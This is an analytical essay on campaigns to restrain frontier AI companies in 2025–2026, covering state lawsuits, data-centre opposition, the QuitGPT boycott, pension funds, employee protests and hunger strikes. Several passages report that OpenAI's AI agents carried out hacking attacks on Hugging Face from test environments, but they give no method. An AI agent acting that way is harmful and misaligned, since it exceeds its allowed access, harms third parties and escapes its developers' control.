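Families have sued OpenAI over suicides and delusions that they blame on ChatGPT, and advocacy groups have helped organise some of the cases. The Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm, represent Allan Brooks, who says the chatbot drew him into a delusion. In its *Amended Complaint* (2025), the Tech Justice Law Project names Altman personally as a defendant and requests a jury, which would not need a theory of superintelligence to understand such a case.

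These lawsuits have also given officials evidence and a reason to act. In September 2025, while reviewing the restructuring, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI about the death of a 16-year-old Californian whose parents had just sued the company. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI had announced parental controls two days before the letter. In its final agreement with California, OpenAI promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

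On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

Lawsuits about chatbots can change a product without slowing the development of new models. Parental controls cost OpenAI very little compared with a pause.

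### Asking a court to stop development

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack goes further because it concerns how OpenAI trains and tests its models. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly built dangerous systems without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he is challenging, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames the attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

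California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI names the OpenAI Foundation as well as the business, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Bonta had accepted the nonprofit as a safeguard a year earlier. The foundation's safety committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as over releases, so it could have demanded better test environments before the attack.

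OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found. That is a poor defence, because the same problem at other labs doesn't excuse OpenAI's. But it matters to campaigners, because an order against OpenAI alone would send some of its customers to rivals with similar problems.

Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The four nonprofits that sued in San Francisco in November want to stop OpenAI's main American rivals as well, but they have a harder case to make.

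The groups' first difficulty is standing, the right to bring a case. Bonta can sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public, but since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending money to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. Public Citizen, which has worked on consumer protection for decades, may meet it more easily than the Irreplaceable Education Fund, whose coalition was three months old when it sued. The judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry.

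### Delay, settlement and federal law

Courts are slow compared with AI companies. Delaware's review took just over a year, and OpenAI released GPT-5 during it. The delay hurt OpenAI because it needed an answer from the attorneys general before it could change its structure. A company that needs no permission benefits from delay, since it can usually carry on until a judge orders it to stop. Bonta's subpoenas have also been slow to produce answers. According to his complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

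Settlements can also limit what other people learn from a case. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle with several families and did not disclose the terms. Grieving parents may have good reasons to accept a private settlement, but it creates no precedent for later families, and the company's internal documents may never become public.

The federal government is the largest threat to the state cases. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* mentions that Donald Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation.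 SB 53 would be the easiest target because it applies only to AI. Charity, nuisance and consumer laws apply to everyone, so Congress would have to write a much broader exemption to protect AI companies from them.

### Data centres

Developers need permission before they can build a data centre. The local council often has to rezone the land or grant a special permit, and other agencies may have to approve the water supply or the pollution from gas turbines. Neighbours can speak at the hearings and vote out council members who ignore them. Most opponents object to noise, water use, pollution or higher electricity bills rather than to advanced AI.

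Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Of that, $18 billion was blocked and the rest delayed. It counted a further $98 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. These figures are now old. They also overstate the effect on frontier developers because they include data centres for ordinary cloud computing.

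A council's refusal may not keep a data centre off its proposed site. In August 2025 Tucson's council voted unanimously against annexing the land for Project Blue, a large data centre whose developer had wanted city water. The developer kept the land, which lay outside the city, and redesigned the project to use less water.

xAI's data centre in Memphis is a more direct test, because the company trains its models there. It ran gas turbines without an air permit, and the civil-rights group NAACP threatened to sue in June 2025. The next month the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The company put turbines for its next data centre over the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi. The neighbours in Memphis got some legal limits on pollution, but xAI got official approval and kept training its models.

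Local opposition could still slow the whole industry if enough places refused permits at once. Suitable sites with enough power are scarce, and a shortage would affect every developer. But a company that can't build in one county will first try another, and some could build abroad, where American campaigners have little influence.

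## Customers, investors and employees

A developer denied a permit in one county can try another, but it needs customers, investors and employees wherever it operates. Campaigners have asked all three groups to withdraw from the frontier developers. The harm to a company depends on how quickly it can replace those who leave. OpenAI can lose a few million ChatGPT users and win others within weeks, while a laboratory may take months to replace a leading researcher.

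### How QuitGPT began

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, started in early February 2026 on Reddit, Instagram and its own website. It first objected to donations to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given the fund $12.5 million, according to Geo News' *‘QuitGPT' explained* (2026). The campaign also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) screened job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. ABP Live's *Why Are People Boycotting ChatGPT?* reports that the actor Mark Ruffalo and the singer Katy Perry supported the campaign.

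OpenAI could not easily resolve either complaint. The Brockmans had donated their own money, so the company could not ask for it back, and Brockman reportedly defended the gift as part of OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. ICE's tool was one indirect use of a model that OpenAI sells to thousands of businesses. The company did not respond publicly during the boycott's first weeks. At the end of the month, it signed a contract that was a much better target for the campaign.

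### The Pentagon agreement

Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to end the contract unless the company let the military use its Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted guarantees that nobody would use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Dario Amodei refused to drop this demand. Trump then ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label that officials usually reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

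Within hours, on 27 February, OpenAI agreed to put its own models on the Pentagon's classified networks. In a statement quoted in Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, QuitGPT accused Sam Altman of accepting a corrupt deal that allowed "killer robots and mass surveillance".

That accusation went further than the contract, parts of which OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon could use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Critics could fairly object that this held the Pentagon to little more than its own rules. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to those rules as they stood at the time, so later changes would not loosen it. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, under its own safety systems, whereas a fully autonomous weapon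 would need a model on board. These are real safeguards if they work as described, but the public cannot check what happens on a classified network.

### How many people quit

QuitGPT's website displays a running total of its supporters, which journalists often repeated. In February the organisers claimed more than 17,000 signed pledges, by the account of TechRadar's *QuitGPT*, and later 700,000, a number that Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026) could not verify. The total passed 1.5 million and then 2.5 million in the week or so after the Pentagon agreement. It had reached four million by June, when Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, wrote about the campaign. OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users in March, so the claims compare as follows:

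| Date | Claimed supporters | Share of 900 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 17,000 | 0.002% |
| Later in February | 700,000 | 0.08% |
| Start of March | 1.5 million | 0.17% |
| First week of March | 2.5 million | 0.28% |
| June | 4 million | 0.44% |

The last share would be lower if ChatGPT gained users between March and June.

FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, people who had promised to stop using the app and people who had only shared news of the boycott. Visitors to the website could tick any of several boxes, only one of which meant they had cancelled, so the figures are not totals of cancelled subscriptions. Some of the jump from 17,000 to 700,000 may therefore reflect a broader count as well as a bigger campaign.

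The distinction between paying and free users matters even more. A free user who leaves saves OpenAI the cost of answering their questions, although a shrinking audience might worry its advertisers and investors. A subscriber on the standard plan pays $20 a month, or $240 a year. If about 830,000 subscribers had cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost revenue equal to the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. That is a third of the 2.5 million, so the boycott could conceivably have cost OpenAI more than the contract brought in, but nobody outside the company knows whether it came close.

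The best independent evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app usage. In the United States, uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, compared with a usual daily change of about 9%, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). One-star reviews rose by 775% on the same day and doubled again on Sunday.

The uninstall figure is dramatic partly because it is a percentage of an unknown number. It covers one day in one country, and deleting an app does not cancel the subscription behind it. New downloads, a better indication of whether ChatGPT could replace the people it lost, fell by 13% on Saturday and a further 5% on Sunday, to about 17% below Friday's level. A drop of that size would be a serious loss if it lasted for a year, but not if it lasted only a week.

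### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended the agreement on Monday 2 March, three days after making it and a day before QuitGPT's protest outside its headquarters. The original text had forbidden "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and the new text added that the Pentagon must not intentionally use the system for any domestic surveillance of Americans. It also covered personal data that the government buys, such as location records and browsing histories, whose use the earlier wording had not ruled out, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

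Altman had gone to the Pentagon to ask for the changes. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2026), he told employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He was probably trying to reassure his staff as much as his customers. Axios attributes the amendment to a widespread backlash that also included civil-liberties critics and thousands of people questioning Altman online. QuitGPT can claim some of the credit, but the speed of the change suggests that OpenAI was reacting to the publicity, since it could not yet have known how many subscribers would stay away. Research on earlier boycotts also found that press coverage mattered more than lost sales.

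The government also conceded little. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance, so the government gave up something it said it did not want. The contract kept the phrase "all lawful purposes" and the clause on weapons, and the new protection did not cover foreigners. When Axios reported on the amendment, the two sides had not formally signed it. OpenAI kept the customer and dropped one of the uses that its critics found most alarming, much as a landmine supplier could promise to stop supplying mines while keeping its other military business.

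### Where the customers went

The Guardian opinion piece *Quit ChatGPT* argued that the great boycotts succeeded because people could easily switch to another brand of coffee or beer. Casual users can leave ChatGPT easily too, although TechRadar points out that people who have built their work around it lose more by leaving than they would by giving up a soft drink. Easy switching also lets rivals pick up the business, and QuitGPT encouraged this by recommending Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, along with some smaller services it considered more private or open.

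Claude gained most visibly. Sensor Tower estimated that its US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, roughly doubling in two days. Appfigures put the second day's increase at 88%, so these estimates are rough. Claude replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. The boycott was not the only cause, because Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl earlier that month and Claude had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten.

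The boycott succeeded for people who wanted to punish OpenAI for its contract. It also rewarded Anthropic for refusing similar terms, which other executives may remember. But it achieved almost nothing for people who fear advanced AI itself, because the money moved from one frontier developer to another and still paid for larger models. Recommending Gemini was odd even by QuitGPT's own standards, since Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons a year earlier.

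In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called on the public to stop using all generative AI. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the labs are knowingly doing something dangerous without consent. Unlike QuitGPT, which asked people only to change supplier, this boycott would not benefit any developer. But it asks people to give up a useful tool altogether, and many now encounter generative AI in software that their employer chose.

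Business customers are more valuable to campaigners than individual subscribers, but harder to win over. More than 11,900 customers each pay Anthropic over $100,000 a year, up from 950, and none accounts for more than a tenth of its revenue, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Campaigners would have to persuade hundreds of them to leave, and they have no equivalent of the hospitals that made the General Electric boycott effective.

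The federal government's ban on Anthropic was a kind of boycott by a customer far more powerful than any campaign could recruit. Anthropic sued rather than yield. In August a judge in California ruled that the government's action was unlawful retaliation, although a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation in September. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Since the White House could not force the company to change its policy by withdrawing its business, a campaign of individual subscribers is unlikely to make it stop training models.

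### Investors and the price of a share

Investors supply the money for chips and data centres. The Business Times puts Anthropic's commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and some running until 2045. About $70 billion falls due within a year. Anthropic's cash and investments, plus the proceeds of its November share offering, would cover roughly a quarter of the total.

Investors ordered several times the number of shares Anthropic offered in its IPO, and the company set a price of $83, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested a week earlier, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). With that much demand, other buyers could replace any investor who declined on principle. That same Wednesday, Max Tegmark and other prominent advocates of AI safety published a "MisAnthropic Statement". It accused Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to serve its commercial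 and political ambitions, according to a hostile account in Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*. The statement did not visibly reduce demand, but most large investors had already placed their orders, so this was not a fair test of its influence.

Anthropic (2026) sold about 956 million new shares in the offering, which raised some $79 billion before fees. A company loses no cash when investors sell shares they already own, so investors who want to withhold money from it must act before its next share sale or loan. Lenders may have the most leverage. Anthropic's shareholders get very little say, as The Business Times notes, but a lender can negotiate reporting duties and vetoes as conditions of a loan. Campaigners against cluster munitions put banks on their lists for this reason, though AI campaigners have so far concentrated on the stock market.

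### The pension funds

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, was the most senior investor to challenge the offering. He oversees pension funds with more than $325 billion in assets. On 15 October he urged Anthropic to delay its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. He borrowed Amodei's argument, writing that a company that wanted prudence about the pace of AI should also be prudent about when it sells shares.

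Levine's funds had about $7 million in Anthropic, or 0.002% of their assets, which was too little for a threat to withdraw it to matter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) relays a post on X saying that the company contacted him after the letter. Mother Jones' *This is familiar territory* (2026) describes the request as ignored. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic may have talked to him, but it still listed on 19 November.

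The listing then increased the city's stake without anyone deciding to increase it, because New York's funds track the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, and buy whatever joins it. A spokesperson said that the funds would "automatically become long-term investors", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. An index fund can't credibly threaten to sell one company's shares unless its trustees first decide to depart from the index. In June, Levine had told Bloomberg (2026) that he would not exclude SpaceX, which owns xAI, because the funds had only ever excluded whole sectors and blacklisting a single company "would be unprecedented for us".

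A few dozen people protested outside the Nasdaq building on the day of Anthropic's listing, and police arrested four of them. Many had come because of concerns about pensions. James Inniss, of New York Communities for Change, said that Anthropic threatened people "pension fund-style" rather than as in the *Terminator* films (Hendrix, 2026, *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*). The Stop Funding Billionaires campaign complained that Wall Street had rewritten its rules to rush large AI companies into retirement accounts. It expected insiders to cash out while slower index funds took the losses (Common Dreams, *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'*).

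This argument gives public-sector unions a direct interest in AI companies, but it creates a problem for campaigners who want to drive down the share price. Once teachers and bus drivers own Anthropic through their pensions, a campaign that halves its value also costs them money. Pension trustees have a legal duty to protect members' retirement income, so they will be more receptive to the claim that the shares are overpriced than to the claim that the company should stop.

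### Shareholder votes

Investors who can't sell their shares can still vote on shareholder resolutions. These are proposals that an investor puts to a company's annual meeting, such as a request that the company report on the risks of its AI. They are usually advisory, but a high vote in favor embarrasses the directors and can lead to negotiations.

The founders of AI companies have mostly protected themselves against losing shareholder votes. All ten shareholder proposals at Meta failed in May 2026. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of the company but casts about 61% of the votes, so a proposal he opposed would lose by about 61% to 39% even if every other shareholder supported it. The overall result therefore understates support among other investors. If Zuckerberg opposes a proposal and it gets 20% of the vote, about half of the other shareholders' votes supported it. Campaigners would do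 well to publish the level of support excluding Zuckerberg's votes.

Anthropic's seven founders hold their 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and issuing more ordinary shares doesn't dilute it. The special share lapses if a supermajority of the founders redeems it, or 450 days after the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. The founders can therefore defeat any proposal they oppose and almost certainly pass any they support. Campaigners might achieve more with requests that Amodei would be embarrassed to refuse, such as regular publication of what Anthropic's outside evaluators find, than with a demand to stop.

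Large pension funds tried to prevent such an arrangement at SpaceX. In May 2026 Levine wrote to Elon Musk together with New York State's comptroller and the head of California's largest public pension fund. They asked for one vote per share or an expiry date for Musk's extra votes, a majority-independent board, and a separate chair, according to the New York City Comptroller. Levine said they received no answer, and SpaceX went public the following month. The letter concerned shareholders' rights rather than safety at xAI, but investors without those rights have little means of raising safety concerns.

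### What a stock market listing changes

Some writers think listed companies will behave more safely. The Korea Times essay *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) argues that investors have a strong reason to want disclosure from a company that relies on AI agents it struggles to supervise. It proposes as a model the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made managers assess their companies' financial controls and often required an auditor to check them. Securities law could similarly require audits of the controls on a developer's AI, which would allow shareholders to sue over safety.

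The opposite worry is that investors will punish caution. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Legal experts made a similar point to NPR. The first evidence favours Anthropic, which announced its pause on new releases soon after listing. Its founders firmly controlled the vote at the time, an arrangement that frustrates campaigners but may have protected a decision many of them welcomed. However, a delay of about six weeks is a milder test than a year-long pause would be.

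OpenAI has put off its own listing. Altman told Fortune in September that it would be an unwise moment to go public, given everything that was happening with safety, according to Сега's *Ръководителят на OpenAI не отрече, че ИИ може да унищожи човечеството* (2026). Safety may have settled the question, but it is too early for campaigners to count this as a victory because the delay had been likely for months. The same article notes that The New York Times had reported in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI did not intend to list in 2026. The company's leaders had reportedly decided this after SpaceX's shares rose on their debut and then fell below the offer price. OpenAI's finance chief had told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or perhaps sooner, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) renunță la listarea la bursă în 2026* (2026).

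Until OpenAI goes public, it has to persuade a relatively small number of large investors, and campaigners could still reach them before they buy, but index funds will buy its shares automatically once they are listed.

### Why researchers have leverage

AI companies can't quickly buy replacements for their employees. Demis Hassabis once said that researchers "individually have a lot of power" because there were not enough of them to go around. Belfield quotes him at the start of an analysis of why AI workers had won several disputes with their employers. He treats bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side while avoiding or absorbing one's own.

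By that measure, AI researchers were in a strong position in 2020. Their employers' products needed constant work, so a company would suffer quickly if its researchers stopped working. Many of those companies sold to the public and feared bad publicity. The researchers could find another job within days, and specialists with little experience earned between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Belfield borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice, which means complaining to change an organisation, and exit, which means leaving it. Managers have more reason to listen to a complaint from someone who could easily leave.

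A reputation for restraint can also help a company recruit. Semafor reported in 2026 that Anthropic's quarrels with the White House, including its stand on autonomous weapons, had mostly improved its standing with the engineers it was competing to hire. For Anthropic, that improvement may have been worth the loss of a $200 million contract.

### Project Maven

The best-known successful campaign by AI workers began in March 2018, when news broke that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract.

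The employees had asked for something specific that Google could easily grant. Maven was a small part of Google's business, as landmine parts were of Motorola's, while losing many researchers would have damaged Google's main business, advertising. The employees changed what Google did, but the Pentagon could still buy the work from other companies, and the data company Palantir became a leading contractor on the project.

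Google employees also had to keep watching what the company was working on. In August 2018 they learned that it was secretly developing a censored search engine for China, and they wrote another open letter. Two of them complained anonymously that fighting one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google's published principles were supposed to spare employees these repeated fights by settling the question of weapons in advance.

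The principles held for six years and eight months, until Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue on 4 February 2025. The list had included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis, who had once described how much power researchers had, explained the change with another executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

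By then employees had less leverage over the company. In 2024 Google had fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Competitors were also taking military work and could still hire. The 2018 protest shows that employees can win a public promise, but holding the company to it took continued pressure, and many of the people who had applied that pressure had left or grown more cautious.

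### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees won a narrower concession in 2025, with outside help. A group of current and former staff called No Azure for Apartheid had been demanding that the company end its contracts with the Israeli military. In May Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its reporting partners revealed that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of a huge number of phone calls by Palestinians on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Protesters set up camp at Microsoft's headquarters that month, and some occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith.

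On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled a set of cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the company's own review found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft's other business with the Israeli military continued.

The employees had asked Microsoft for more than a year to end the contracts, but the company acted within two months after reporters published the evidence. Smith could act on the reported breach of the company's terms of service without accepting the protesters' view of the war. Staff pressure may still explain why he acted so quickly and in public. Microsoft dismissed several of the protesters, including two who had entered Smith's office.

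### What weakens employees

Dismissal works best against people who act in small numbers, like the handful of engineers Microsoft could easily spare. OpenAI could not have lost most of its staff so easily in November 2023. After the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within four days. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how investors also pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

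No campaign has shown nearly as much leverage as the employees did, and they used it to overrule the board that was meant to restrain the company. Their motives included loyalty to Altman and anger at how little the board explained. They also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares at a high valuation was in doubt without him.

Equity has since become a much larger consideration. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, by NPR's figures, or about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who have more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is closer to $17 million. On that lower average, a pause that reduced the share price by a tenth would cost an employee about $1.7 million, though holdings differ greatly between early and recent recruits.

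Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors, for example over whether to hold back a model for more tests. But wealth can also make employees independent, because someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign on principle. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Equity probably influences employees most just before they can sell it.

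Contract terms discourage employees from speaking out after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Employees still have ordinary duties of confidentiality, so one who believes that a model is dangerous may be unable to publish the test results that would prove it.

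Conviction may keep more employees from quitting than money does. Many researchers at Anthropic joined because they thought a careful company should be at the frontier, and anyone who believes that will see resigning as handing the work to someone less careful. Protesters who urge these employees to quit are asking them to accept either that a less careful replacement would make little difference or that enough colleagues would follow them to slow the company down.

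### The speed of development

Employee protests up to 2025 were mostly about particular customers. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" was about the speed of AI development itself. Slowing development is far harder for an employer than giving up a contract such as Project Maven, because it affects the company's main business and therefore everything else the company does.

Two months later Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed access for outside evaluators, then common safety standards among leading companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei stressed that slowing down did not mean stopping. StartupCafe reports that Altman and Musk both supported the plan, and that Altman described the pace of development as a central topic of discussion inside OpenAI. The attack on Hugging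 Face, which also happened in July, gave executives a strong reason of their own to reconsider, so the similar titles are not enough to credit the letter.

Individual employees have also helped campaigners by saying in public what their colleagues say in private. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that their warnings were not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Marcus quoted him at the start of his case for a boycott. A statement like Hubinger's carries more weight than a chief executive's warning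 in a prospectus, because he wasn't making it at lawyers' request or to sell shares.

Researchers may lose leverage as AI companies hand more work to their models, because employees can't exert pressure by refusing tasks that models already do. Belfield's argument rested on researchers' scarcity, but Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to The Korea Times. It also designs experiments and helps to evaluate new models. People still choose the research and judge the results, so a company that lost its best scientists would suffer badly today.

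## Marches, hunger strikes and civil disobedience

Campaigners who want AI researchers to use their leverage while they still have it often try to reach them outside their workplaces. At the September 2026 march in San Francisco, protesters urged staff to quit and chalked "Extinction is on the table" on the ground, Africanews reports.

Organisers hold marches to show how many people care about an issue, while hunger strikers try to show the strength of their own commitment. Protesters who block a company's entrance hope to disrupt its work, and if police arrest them, they may get to argue their case at trial.

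### The marches

| Date | Place | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 28 February 2026 | London: OpenAI, Google, Meta | More than 300 | Chief executives publicly support a pause |
| Saturday 21 March | San Francisco: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Nearly 200 | Chief executives commit to a conditional pause |
| Saturday 11 July | San Francisco: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Over 200 to about 400 | The same, plus an international agreement |
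| Thursday 17 September | San Francisco: OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | Dozens | A pause until there are stronger safeguards and a treaty |
| Tuesday 20 October | 50 US cities and college campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI | A freeze while the public and Congress set rules |
| Thursday 19 November | San Francisco: Anthropic | More than 100 | An end to recursive self-improvement |

The London figure comes from the organisers' press release (PauseAI, 2026), and the March figure from Michaël Trazzi. The lower July figure comes from the San Francisco Chronicle, as relayed by Hindustan Times, while Hunter (2026) writes only of "hundreds" in *Photos*.

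Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said in February that every protest his group held was bigger than the last. In San Francisco, however, turnout fell after July, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month and gave campaigners their best example yet of AI out of control. The drop was partly because the three largest marches were on Saturdays and the later protests were on working days. But walkouts are meant to happen on working days, and two dozen people is a poor turnout for one in the city where the industry is based.

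Even a crowd of 400 is small for a protest movement. The September march passed Dreamforce, a technology conference that brought about 43,000 people to the city and whose speakers included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The organisers may have gained more from reaching that audience than from the size of the march.

A march can also help a campaign by recruiting people who go on to take other action. Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher who joined the July march, told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations might not change much alone but could move people to contact their representatives. The Tea Party, the American conservative movement, provides good evidence for this. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compared places where rain kept people away from Tea Party rallies on 15 April 2009 with places that stayed dry. Republicans did better in the dry places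 in the 2010 elections, and each additional protester brought in more than one extra Republican vote.

The Tea Party rallied across the country, in districts whose representatives had to worry about re-election. AI protesters have mostly marched past company offices in a few large cities, where they can embarrass executives but have little influence over most of Congress. Irreplaceable's walkout in 50 places was closer to the Tea Party's approach, if enough people turned up outside those cities.

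PauseAI organised the London march with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on the harms of existing AI products, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. Afterwards the marchers held a meeting modelled on a citizens' assembly to discuss what responsible AI development would look like. The meeting was an attempt to gather the public's views, though the companies were not obliged to listen to them.

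### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike needs only one person, so it suits a movement that is still too small for large marches. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began one beside the entrance to Anthropic's headquarters. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" and help repair the harm he said they had done (Morgan, *Inside the AI resistance*, 2026). He also wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risks of AI and call for an end to its development (Gazetteer SF, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Days later Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London.

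Reichstadter lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. He said he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down". Business Insider, The Verge and other outlets covered the protests, but Morgan reports that neither company responded.

A meeting would have taken Amodei an hour, and he had already publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction. He may have worried that agreeing to see one hunger striker would encourage others. Reichstadter's remaining demand was that Amodei oppose his company's main business, and bad press alone was unlikely to make him do so.

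A hunger strike is good evidence that the striker is sincere, since people rarely starve themselves for something they don't believe, but it is no evidence that he is right. Reichstadter had also gone without food for two weeks over climate change in 2022, and had spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. An observer could reasonably conclude that he is an unusually committed activist and learn little about AI. A researcher who had never protested before would probably be more persuasive, especially to former colleagues.

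Elliot Callender required Anthropic to meet only one of his conditions for ending his hunger strike, and some, such as the warning label, were easy to meet. Tom's Hardware reports that a second protester had joined him by the third day and that Callender planned to protest at OpenAI next. He also urged Californians to telephone Governor Gavin Newsom and ask for a legislative session on recursive self-improvement, which they could do whether or not Anthropic responded. He was still refusing food on 2 December, two days after Amodei announced Anthropic's pause on releasing new models, so he evidently did not think the pause met any of his conditions.

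A hunger strike is a weak tactic against a company that is prepared to say nothing, unless the public blames the company for what happens to the striker. The striker can stop after a month, which shows the company that it can wait, or continue and risk dying.

### Blockades and occupations

Members of Stop AI blocked the entrance to an OpenAI office twice in the autumn of 2024 and blocked the road outside another office once. When Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner were expecting to go on trial, Stop AI said in a notice of the trial that they would argue that OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone".

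The first Stop AI case to reach a jury concerned a later blockade, on 22 February 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) describes how protesters chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain. The blockade probably disrupted little work because it was a Saturday.

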